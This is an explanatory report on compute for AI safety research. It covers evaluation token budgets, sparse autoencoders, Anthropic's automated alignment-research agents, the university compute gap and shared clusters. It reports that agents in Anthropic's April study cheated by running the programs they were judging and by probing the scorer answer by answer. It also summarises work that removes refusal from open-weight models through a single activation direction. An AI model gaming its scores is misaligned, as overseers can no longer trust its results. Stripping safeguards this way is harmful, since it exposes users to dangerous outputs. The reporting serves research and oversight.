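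Longer runs can also reveal abilities that shorter ones miss. AISI found that a model's success rate rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the tokens. If each doubling adds five percentage points, a 20-point gain takes 16 times the tokens. AISI's results for software tasks improved by about 25% when the limit rose from one million to ten million tokens, according to The Decoder, and about 8% of the cybersecurity tasks were solved only with more than ten million.

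A tight token limit can make a dangerous model look safe. AISI compared the length of 289 software and hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve them, and found that longer tasks needed more. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the evaluator may mistake an unfinished run for a lack of ability. One test, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for tests of this kind and found that its performance was still improving when it reached the limit.

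The token budget also changes the trend that policymakers see. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, and it used a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its suite of shorter tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. When AISI estimated the trend at 50 million tokens, it was about 60% steeper.

Outside evaluators may be unable to use a larger budget even if they have one. Several told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that companies sometimes gave them days instead of weeks to test a model before its release, over a single connection that they shared with other testers and that limited how much they could send. At a limit of a million tokens a minute, the 50-billion-token evaluation in the first table would take almost five weeks. Scarce chips are one possible reason for such limits,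 but Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, gave Axios a different one. He said companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them and are badly placed to demand more. If he is right, cheaper chips alone would not give evaluators more time or higher limits.

### Training tools to read a model's activations

Some interpretability methods need very little compute. A probe, for instance, is a small classifier trained to detect one thing in a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. The researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find the meaningful patterns without the researcher specifying them, and it needs far more compute.

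At one point inside the model, the activations for one token are a list of *n* numbers, **x**. The autoencoder converts this into a much longer list, **f**, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original:

**f** = σ(W₁**x** + b₁)

**x̂** = W₂**f** + b₂

Here σ is a function that sets small values to zero, and training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make this quantity as small as possible:

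‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in **f**)

The first part is the error in the rebuilt list, and λ sets the penalty for each entry used. If the training works, each entry responds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a writing style.

For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. They first had to run the models over billions of tokens and save the activations. At a typical point in the smallest model, each token produces 2,304 numbers, which take up 9,216 bytes, so eight billion tokens fill about 74 terabytes. The team did this at three points in every layer of two models, which had 26 and 42 layers, and at a few points in a third model. In total, it stored about 20 pebibytes, or more than 22 million gigabytes.

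Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them. But the disks had to be fast, because each autoencoder for the nine-billion-weight model needed more than a gibibyte of data per second to keep the chips from sitting idle.

Training one autoencoder takes a manageable amount of compute. With eight of Google's older chips, Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds for an autoencoder with 131,000 entries, so eight billion tokens would take about a day. Gemma Scope took much more compute because it contains more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different values of λ. The team wanted an autoencoder for every layer because a model may spread a single piece of reasoning across many layers.

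The whole Gemma Scope project used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's, according to Google DeepMind (2024). Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that 1,000 H100s do about 10²⁴ operations in two months, so Gemma Scope would take roughly 90,000 H100-hours, or about $250,000 at the October 2026 transaction price. This rough conversion leaves out storage and engineers' time, and Google did not pay this amount because it used its own chips.

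*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor to *Gemma Scope*, covered five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion weights. Google DeepMind (2025) puts its storage at about 110 petabytes, roughly five times that of the first project. It also includes tools that follow a computation across several layers at once. In the simplest design, each tool connects every layer to every later one, so doubling the number of layers takes about four times the computation. McDougall and colleagues used a more efficient method, which makes the growth close to proportional, and started from their finished single-layer tools instead of training from scratch. Even so, they trained the version that spans every layer only for the two smallest models.

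Google released the Gemma Scope autoencoders for anyone to download, so other researchers don't have to repeat this work. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used some of them and trained others on about 50 million tokens at one layer of the smallest Gemma 2 model. That is one-eightieth as many tokens as Gemma Scope's least-trained autoencoders received, and the activations would take up less than 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. However, outsiders can closely study only the models that a large company has chosen to cover.

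Influential work can also be done without such tools. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded activations while chat models read harmful and harmless requests, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. Removing the resulting direction from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. The method needs short lists of prompts and no training. The result mattered for safety because it showed how easily someone could strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, report that AI agents used the same idea to help a small model resist harmful requests.

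### Anthropic's experiment with nine agents

In these projects, people chose the experiments and computers ran them. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme gave both jobs to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on a standard problem in safety research, which is how a weak supervisor can train a model more capable than itself. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems that outperform them.

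The weak supervisor was a model with half a billion weights, and the strong student had four billion. Both are open-weight models from the Qwen family. The student had to learn which of two chatbot replies people preferred, but its only teacher was the weak model, which often got the answer wrong. The agents were looking for ways of training that would let the student do better than its teacher. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

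PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after training on correct answers − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. A student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, a store of shared code, and a server that scored its attempts. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, because otherwise the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. One training run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many methods.

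Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work. Their work cost about $18,000 in tokens and model training, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The people adjusted known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit unlimited attempts for scoring. This lets an agent improve its score partly by luck, for example by training the same model from many random starting points and keeping the best. Some agents also cheated. On a coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the answers. In other cases, they changed one answer at a time and used the score to work out which answers were correct. The researchers had not predicted any of the cheating they found, but they disqualified it.

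A fairer test is to try the methods on problems the agents hadn't practised on. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, the latter about double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse.

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system. The result improved by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, it had scored 0.78. The researchers therefore seem never to have tested the 0.97 method on a commercial model. Wen and colleagues suspect they set up the test badly. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed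 on.

### The August follow-up

Chen and colleagues next gave agents problems closer to everyday safety work: correcting ten faults in open-weight models with between two and seven billion weights. The faults included deception, invented facts and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had described an earlier Anthropic agent that also trained models to correct faults such as sycophancy.

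Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200 GPU. At that rate, the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues monitored took about 800 GPU-hours to train, less than a third of the time available on eight GPUs over two weeks. That figure excludes testing the trained models and running the agents. The agents cost about $4 an hour in tokens, while the study's human researchers earned $150 an hour.

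The best methods closed much of the gap to a perfect score in some cases and less in others, ranging from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). The gains carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is much better evidence of transfer than the April study had, although the larger models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

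On the seven faults for which people also submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours. The 28 safety researchers who took part had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their ideas, which is most of what the agents did. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is probably a little too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also detected cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, but none of the methods they reported came from those attempts.

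In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected faults in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This seems to counter the disappointing result of the production test in April. However, the trial covered only the ten faults in the study, and Anthropic did not check whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

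### Compute in place of researchers

Before these experiments, a small safety team could use only a limited number of chips, because its members had to think of each experiment, write the code and interpret the result. Wen and colleagues describe the shortage of people as the main limit on safety research, and propose running thousands of AI agents at once. If that works, a team of any size can always put more chips to use.

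In the April experiment, two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours. At $150 an hour, their work would cost $16,800, close to the agents' $18,000. The agents reached a far better score for about the same money, which went to chips and tokens instead of salaries. At $22 an hour each, nine agents running all year would cost about $1.7 million, and a thousand would cost $528,000 a day.

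The whole time AI research agents run, they use chips that could otherwise serve Anthropic's customers, whereas a human researcher reading a paper uses no GPU time. Organisations with plenty of compute gain more from automating research than those with good researchers but few chips.

There are reasons to expect a smaller effect. When the April agents planned their own work, they ran quick checks that used little compute before committing to full training. The approach also works only when a score can measure the agents' progress, and many safety questions have no such score. Anthropic expects the main difficulty to move from having ideas to checking them. People will have to do some of that checking, which would limit how many agents are worth running. But some of it will be repeated evaluation, which uses more tokens.

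The extra compute that automated research needs will depend mostly on how long each experiment takes. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults may appear only after a model has worked as an agent for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. If each of 150 attempts needed eight GPUs for three days instead of one GPU for half an hour, the total would rise from 75 GPU-hours to 86,400, about as much as all of Gemma Scope used.

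## University labs and the compute gap

In April 2024 a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs for an experiment, and only for days at a time, according to a survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). An experiment that needs 86,400 GPU-hours would take 900 days on four GPUs. By the end of that year OpenAI had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s. Researchers call this difference the compute gap or compute divide. It matters for safety because university researchers can study AI models without working for a company that sells them.

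### How companies overtook universities

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took off in 2012, after a network that ran on GPUs won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. Few researchers had expected this, so Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, treated it as a natural experiment. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. Some of these conferences covered AI, while others covered fields such as software engineering that deep learning had hardly changed. Ahmed and Wahed used the non-AI conferences to estimate how much each type of institution would have published at AI conferences without the boom, and compared that with the real numbers:

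| Type of institution | Extra papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Largest technology firms | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The top universities gained almost as much as the companies, often by working with them, while lower-ranked universities lost ground. These shifts are measured effects, as long as the other conferences are a fair comparison, but the role of compute is inferred. Ahmed and Wahed analysed the wording of the papers and found that large firms published more on deep learning than universities did, which fits a shortage of GPUs at universities. But the same firms were also hiring professors (180 from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, in a count Ahmed and Wahed cite) and had data that nobody else could use, and either of these could produce the same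 pattern.

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, counted models instead of papers, starting from a list of 650 notable models that had advanced the state of the art, drawn many citations or mattered historically. In the early 2010s academic labs built about 65% of the models in the most compute-intensive quarter. By the early 2020s their share was about 10%, and in 2022 companies working without universities built 81%. Lack of money explains part of the decline, but universities also rarely employ the specialist engineers who keep a large cluster running.

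Universities have not recovered since. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. The consultancy BCG, citing Stanford's AI Index for 2026, puts industry's share of notable frontier models above 90%. These counts show who builds famous models but not who does useful research, because a small model trained to test one hypothesis would hardly ever be included.

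### What researchers said they had

The earliest of the large surveys, reported in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023), dates from July 2021, well before ChatGPT. It received answers from 312 people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Of the 229 who said how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight. In the previous year, a lack of compute had prevented 57.4% of respondents from running an experiment important to one of their projects.

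Fifteen people in Lee and colleagues' survey had more than 100 GPUs each, and together they held 85.6% of all the GPUs reported. Everyone else had few, including researchers at small companies, who reported nearly as few as students, so the survey did not show a clear gap between academia and industry. About a third of respondents often or always failed to reproduce earlier results because they lacked compute, and students had the most trouble. Peer reviewers had asked 30% of respondents for extra experiments that they lacked the resources to run, which could make a finished study hard to publish.

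The 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues was much smaller, covering 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in several countries, most of them PhD students. It gives more detail about how they got their chips. Since 85% had no budget for cloud computing, they depended on university-owned machines and usually waited in a queue for them. One respondent described waits of two to three days, and another said they were much longer before conference deadlines. 41% said their cluster could not run one job across several machines, which limited their experiments to what fitted on a single server. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction at three out of five or lower.

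Conditions varied widely even within this small group. A Swiss respondent was expecting a national system with 10,000 H100s for the country's universities to share. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four RTX 3090s, which are chips made for desktop computers.

Both teams recruited partly through social media, and people frustrated about GPUs are probably more likely to answer a survey about them. Lee and colleagues say that their sample does not represent the field. The percentages are therefore rough, though later studies of published papers support the figure of about four GPUs.

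### What an academic budget can train

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model starts from random weights and learns from a very large dataset. Most academics skip it and fine-tune a pre-trained model, which means training it a little further on a smaller dataset. In the 2024 survey, 17% of researchers reported pre-training models with fewer than a billion weights. Khandelwal and colleagues wanted to know how much more academics could do with their existing hardware.

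Researchers estimated training times for models whose developers had published the full training procedure. They timed a few training steps on different machines and multiplied by the total number of steps. Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights, needs 143,000 steps, which take 18 days at about 11 seconds each.

The developers of Pythia-1B trained it on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Four A100s would take 41 days with default software settings and 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, with the best settings. Part of the saving over the original run comes from newer chips and the rest from two kinds of software technique. Some techniques have no drawback for the user, such as a program that rewrites the model's operations to suit the chip. Others save memory but take extra time, such as recalculating activations instead of storing them, or splitting the model's data among the GPUs so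 that each holds only a part.

Memory-saving techniques can speed up training despite the delay they add, because the memory they free lets each GPU process more examples at once. It is hard to guess which combination of techniques will work, so Khandelwal and colleagues tested up to 22 combinations for each model and machine, which took a few hours each time. The best combination was on average 2.3 times faster than the median one, and the median was slower than using no such technique.

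With the best settings they found, and at hardware prices from September 2024, three machines would take this long to train the Pythia models:

| Model size | Eight RTX 3090s (about $21,000) | Four A100s (about $85,000) | Eight H100s (about $250,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights | 3 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| 410 million | 19 days | 12 days | 3 days |
| 1 billion | 30 days | 18 days | 4 days |
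| 2.8 billion | 177 days | 71 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 1,250 days | 170 days | 32 days |

The paper's title comes from two other ways to train the billion-weight model. Four H100s cost about $130,000 and take eight days, while two RTX 3090s cost about $4,000 and take more than 100 days.

An experiment usually requires training more than one model, however. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing certain documents from the training data makes a model safer. Training three models with the documents and three without them would take 108 days on four A100s, far longer than the typical respondent could keep those GPUs.

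Renting is quicker if the researcher has the money. One run on four H100s takes 768 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,700 at the median advertised rate in October 2026, and six runs would cost about $16,300. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of a run at only $600 on H100s that the university owns, but that figure spreads the purchase price over five years of constant use and leaves out electricity and staff.

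Efficient methods made training about 4.3 times faster on average than default settings. That is a large gain for one lab, but it happens only once. The training compute of notable models doubles roughly every five months, according to Allen and Taufer, so the leading developers increase their compute by the same factor in less than a year. Models are also trained on more data than before. OLMo-1B, a later open model of the same size as Pythia-1B, was trained on ten times as many tokens, so training it on four A100s would take about six months.

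The estimates are also somewhat optimistic, because Khandelwal and colleagues timed training steps on random data and did not train the models to the end. A real run can crash, or the model can fail to learn.

### Newer figures from 2025 and 2026

A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many different tasks. Foundation models were the subject of 2% of papers accepted at eight leading AI conferences in 2022 and 35% in 2024, according to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The study identified 5,889 such papers among 34,828 and surveyed 229 authors. The median accepted paper on foundation models used four GPUs, and the usual range of one to eight changed little over the period.

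Researchers could study much larger models with the same few GPUs because they mostly used models that someone else had trained, most commonly from Meta's open-weight Llama family. Only about 13% of the papers dealt with pre-training, and those used significantly more GPUs than the rest. The median of four GPUs is probably a little low. Few papers stated their hardware, but Hao and colleagues were able to compare 140 papers with their authors' own accounts, and 46% of those authors had used more GPUs than they had reported. Some of the extra GPUs were for experiments left out of the papers.

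Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, looked at the speed of chips as well as their number. They covered 13,921 papers by university and company researchers from three NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025, and recorded the largest set of GPUs each paper mentioned. Among papers with enough detail, the median set could do 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025, about as many as four A100s. This 14-fold rise came mostly from newer chips and somewhat more of them in each machine.

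Doubling every five months would multiply the training compute of notable models by about 4,000 over five years. The typical researcher's hardware also improved a great deal, but it fell far behind. The two growth figures are not strictly comparable, because a lab can also run its machines for longer, but longer runs could not make up a 300-fold difference.

Allen and Taufer's November 2026 essay has no new GPU survey and reuses the April 2024 figure of four per researcher. Most of its newer evidence concerns money. Among American computing departments that award PhDs, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. The US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, although its total funding held steady. The success rate of applications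 fell from 26% to 19%, so an average researcher now has to write about five applications to win one grant, up from about four. Poorer universities have fewer staff to help with this work. Allen and Taufer leave the effect on research for the field to investigate, but the figures suggest that the funding gap between universities is growing, in line with the gap Ahmed and Wahed saw in publications.

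Germany has a similar divide. According to *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026), 55 of 64 universities have their own computing cluster, but only eight of the 38 more practically focused universities of applied sciences do. Having a cluster on campus doesn't guarantee access. Of the 87 clusters in the study, ten serve only particular research groups and twelve require outsiders to submit a proposal for peer review. The study measures most clusters by their ordinary processor cores, so it gives little indication of how many could train an AI model.

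### Indian universities share what they have

In November 2026 Mint reported that a shortage of affordable computing was pushing Indian universities to share GPUs. The Manipal Institute of Technology in Bengaluru has eight GPUs for all its students and researchers who work on AI. Cochin University of Science and Technology has 24 A100s and lets researchers from other institutions use them for a fee. RV University, also in Bengaluru, is discussing an arrangement with its neighbours that would let one campus use another's machines after the other closes for the night.

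Buying more chips is expensive. In India an H100 costs between 2.55 million and 5 million rupees, so the GPUs for one eight-chip server would cost 20 to 40 million rupees, not counting the rest of the machine. The Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur plans a 2 billion rupee computing facility as part of a $1 billion fundraising campaign, a scale few universities could match.

India's government offers researchers GPUs at subsidised rates through its IndiaAI Mission. But RV University's vice-chancellor, Ram Kumar Kakani, said academia's share of that compute had been "very small", and universities want access they can count on for long projects. He suggested attaching a fixed number of GPU-hours to every research grant, which would mean that scientists who had won funding for a project would not have to compete again for the chips.

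These accounts come from administrators, several of whom are seeking funds or partners. Mint gives no figures for how many projects have stopped or shrunk, but experts warned that researchers might have to scale back work on Indian languages, agriculture and healthcare.

### Is compute what holds researchers back?

In June 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed AI researchers in the United States. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analyses the 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Asked about their most significant recent project, 90% of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people, while about a fifth would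 first buy compute.

Researchers also told Gelles and colleagues that they had turned down or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Academics and industry researchers reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours on their most compute-intensive projects and being similarly worried about the future. CSET concluded that compute was not "an all-purpose lever for promoting AI progress", and that governments should combine it with policies to develop talent.

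The results conflict less with the other surveys than they seem to. In the CSET survey, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute. Lee et al. found that 57.4% of respondents had been unable to run an important experiment, but did not ask whether the same people had also been short of data or colleagues. A researcher can be short of compute, data and colleagues and still consider compute the smallest problem.

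The date of the CSET survey also matters, because it came before ChatGPT and the surge in foundation model research. When CSET first published the results in April 2023, some people still saw large language models as an exception. Musser, the lead author of the first report, argued in The Hill that policy should fit the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models". A year later, a third of the accepted papers at the leading conferences were about foundation models. But the date can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues had found widespread shortages a year before CSET's survey. They surveyed only people in NLP, where large models arrived early, while CSET's sample included many people in robotics, computer vision and other fields.

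Selection affects the CSET survey too. The survey drew on a list of about 31,000 researchers, most of whom had published in leading conferences or journals, and fewer than 2% of that number responded. People who had left research because they couldn't get GPUs, or had never published at that level, were less likely to be on the list.

Researchers also choose projects that suit their hardware. One of CSET's respondents wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. This person could truthfully report never having rejected a project for lack of compute, as 43% of respondents did. The heaviest users of compute worried most about getting enough, and the academics among them worried most of all. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people who choose compute-intensive work come to feel the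 limits more. If so, the survey shows that most researchers had found work they could do with their chips, but not what work they would have chosen with more.

Academia and industry used similar numbers of GPU-hours, but Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have been using slower GPUs. An A100 can do more than four times as much arithmetic in an hour as an RTX 3090.

The 2026 study of NLP papers seems to support CSET. Between 2020 and 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of the reported computing power, but only 27% to 32% of citations and 20% to 33% of awards. After Chen, Bao and colleagues adjusted for topic, year and conference, a tenfold increase in hardware was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. Hardware explained less than half a percent of the variation between papers.

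That result is good evidence that a researcher with modest hardware can write an influential paper. It is much weaker evidence that compute doesn't limit research, because the study covers only published papers and misses projects that never started for lack of GPUs. None of these studies compares similar researchers who did and did not receive extra chips, which would be the most direct test.

The evidence suggests that compute is the main obstacle for a minority of academic projects, mostly those that pre-train models or need very large ones. That minority has probably grown since 2022 and may grow further if AI agents take over more of the work of running experiments, as in Anthropic's 2026 trials.

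### What this means for safety research

None of these surveys asked about safety research separately. The nearest category is security, which Hao and colleagues defined to include resistance to attacks and privacy protection. Papers on security used slightly fewer GPUs than others, but the difference could be due to chance. Claims about how the compute gap affects safety research are therefore mostly inferences from how academics work in general.

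University hardware is best suited to studying finished models. With a few GPUs, researchers can study the activations of an open-weight model, try to break its safeguards or see how fine-tuning changes its behaviour. The experiment that removed a model's ability to refuse requests was of this kind. In the 2024 survey, 57% of academics used their GPUs to analyse models. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is an earlier example of a finished model that academics studied. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the number of papers on BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Google's decision to release BERT gave academics a good model to study and strongly influenced which model they chose.

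Other questions, such as whether filtering the training data prevents a large model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, require control over pre-training. A university can test this on a model with a billion weights, but only an organisation with far more chips can check whether the result holds in a model hundreds of times larger. In 2022, companies alone built 16 of the 23 new models with more than a billion weights, and universities alone built one. Companies will therefore probably conduct or support much of the research on how training produces unsafe behaviour in the largest models.

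Khandelwal and colleagues describe what can go wrong when few people can afford such experiments. Researchers at first attributed the success of CLIP, a 2021 model that connects images with text, mainly to its training objective. Later experiments that changed one thing at a time showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. A mistaken belief about why a safety technique works could last just as long if only its developer can afford to repeat the training.

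Besiroglu and colleagues argue that the compute gap also weakens independent scrutiny. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, they found that about 81% of all-academic teams had released their code, and estimated that the rate was about 32 percentage points lower for all-industry teams. Outsiders have more trouble checking a result without the code. The researchers also argue that academics gain from publishing a model's flaws, while a company that does so risks its reputation and may reveal trade secrets.

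Companies, however, have commercial reasons to find faults in their products, and they can see how a model behaves with millions of real users, which university labs can't. Besiroglu and colleagues accept both points but doubt that the commercial incentive is strong enough, since customers and regulators understand the risks poorly. None of these studies measured how many safety problems outsiders missed for lack of compute.

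Extra GPUs would help academics study the largest open-weight models, which few of them can run, but would not give them access to the internals of closed models. Kimi K2.6 needs about 500 gigabytes of memory. Four A100s, a good allocation by the standards of the 2024 survey, have at most 320. A server with eight has up to 640 and could hold the model, but even the better-equipped academics in that survey could usually get eight GPUs only for days at a time.

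## Shared computing for safety researchers

A researcher who needs 16 GPUs for two weeks a year does not have to own them. If many people share one large cluster, each can use a big part of it while the others write code or read results. The non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) opened a free cluster for safety research in February 2023. Researchers can also run experiments remotely on a large model hosted by another institution, or ask a company or charity for computing credits.

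### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

By late 2025 the cluster had 256 A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. A fast network connects its 32 eight-GPU servers, so one job can run across several of them, which many university clusters don't allow. CAIS runs the machines on Oracle's commercial cloud. Running all 256 GPUs for a year takes about 2.24 million GPU-hours, so a price increase of one dollar per GPU-hour would add about $2.2 million a year, unless a contract fixes the price.

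The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) approves each project on its cluster separately. The lead researcher submits a proposal and can add up to four collaborators, or more with permission. CAIS reviews projects in early February, June and October, and approval lasts until the next review or the one after it. Researchers must report on their work at each review to keep their access. When they ask for an extension, CAIS considers the new proposal and what the team has already produced on the cluster. Early-career researchers usually get access to only some of the servers.

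CAIS excludes work that improves a model's general abilities, such as its accuracy on typical tasks, even if the model becomes safer as a result. Developers already have a commercial reason to fund that work, so excluding it leaves more free GPUs for research that companies have less reason to fund. Researchers who define safety more broadly than CAIS must find GPUs elsewhere. CAIS particularly welcomes work on language models' resistance to attacks and on their internal workings.

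Researchers with full access have no limit on GPUs or GPU-hours. SLURM, a scheduling program that many research clusters use, sets the order in which jobs start. A job moves up the queue the longer it waits, but it ranks lower if it needs many GPUs or if the researcher's group has already used more than other groups. A group that asks for 16 GPUs when four would do will wait longer for its next job to start, even though nobody charges it for the extra 12.

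No job may run for more than 48 hours without permission from CAIS staff. The 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, which would take 170 days to train on four A100s, would take about 11 days on 64 A100s if the work divided perfectly among them. Without permission for a longer run, a researcher would have to split the training into six jobs, save the partly trained model after each, and queue again for a quarter of the cluster. Staff can also move a job up the queue, so a very large experiment depends partly on persuading them.

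The cluster is busiest before the deadlines of three major AI conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, when many researchers want to run their last experiments at the same time. In those weeks, researchers may be unable to reserve GPUs in advance, and CAIS may leave the order of jobs entirely to SLURM, which gives no extra priority to a job that a paper depends on.

### What the cluster produced

By November 2023, CAIS had given about 200 people working on 63 projects access to the cluster, which had contributed to 32 papers (Center for AI Safety, 2023). If all 63 projects had run at once, each would have had about four GPUs, the same number as a typical academic. Projects benefited because they could use far more than four while others were idle. By the end of 2024, the totals had reached about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them from that year (Center for AI Safety, 2024).

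These figures measure how much people used the cluster, not how much of the research would have happened without it. When CAIS surveyed its users in 2023, 70% of the labs that responded said their project would not have been possible in its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had significantly sped up their work. CAIS did not say how many labs responded, and people who receive free GPUs have a reason to praise the programme. Some of the projects in the 70% might also have gone ahead as smaller studies.

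Some of the papers probably needed the cluster much less than others. In one project on the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) list, Pranav Gade and colleagues showed that they could make Meta's Llama 2 refuse fewer than 1% of harmful instructions for a few hundred dollars. They could probably have found that money elsewhere, although earlier attempts may have cost more. The list also includes a method for detecting Android malware, which helps protect phones but does not make AI systems safer, and several papers by CAIS's own director, Dan Hendrycks. A better test would compare the projects CAIS accepted with those it narrowly turned down, and count how many of the rejected teams published anyway.

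By late 2025, most safety researchers could no longer apply to use the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compute cluster. In September, CAIS was accepting new outside applicants only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. In November, its public application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was closed and carried a note that it was primarily for professors because of "current limited capacity". CAIS still featured the cluster on its home page in November 2026, but without any terms for new applicants.

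This is more direct evidence that safety researchers went without GPUs than the complaints from inside AI companies, few of which concerned safety. It does not show that the chip market caused the shortage, because the restrictions came before the price rises of 2026 and CAIS may simply have lacked the money to rent more GPUs. The Schmidt Sciences rule excludes researchers with no grant, who may need free GPUs most.

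### One copy of a model for many researchers

Even with access to the CAIS cluster, it is hard to study the largest open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and in the usual 16-bit format each takes two bytes:

405 billion weights × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

8 GPUs × 80 gigabytes = 640 gigabytes

The model does not fit on one of the cluster's servers, so a researcher needs two servers (16 GPUs) to run even one prompt. If 16 research groups each loaded their own copy, they would fill all 256 GPUs with identical weights, and many of the GPUs would sit idle between experiments. Rounding each weight to one byte would halve the memory needed, but it would also slightly change the activations, which interpretability researchers want to measure.

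The groups could instead share one copy. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project that the computer scientist David Bau leads at Northeastern University in Boston, lets them do this over the internet. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, explain how an experiment reaches the model:

1. The researcher writes the experiment with NNsight, a free programming library, and names the points in the model to read or change. The researcher's own computer holds only an outline of the model, without its weights.
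2. NNsight does not run these commands immediately. It records them as a graph, which lists each operation and the step of the model's calculation where it belongs.
3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file.
4. NDIF passes the graph to the GPUs that hold the model. Each GPU has only a slice of a very large model, so all of them receive the whole graph.
5. The model processes the researcher's prompt. At each point named in the graph, NDIF carries out the researcher's operation, such as copying an activation or replacing it, and the calculation continues.
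6. NDIF sends back only the results that the researcher asked to keep.

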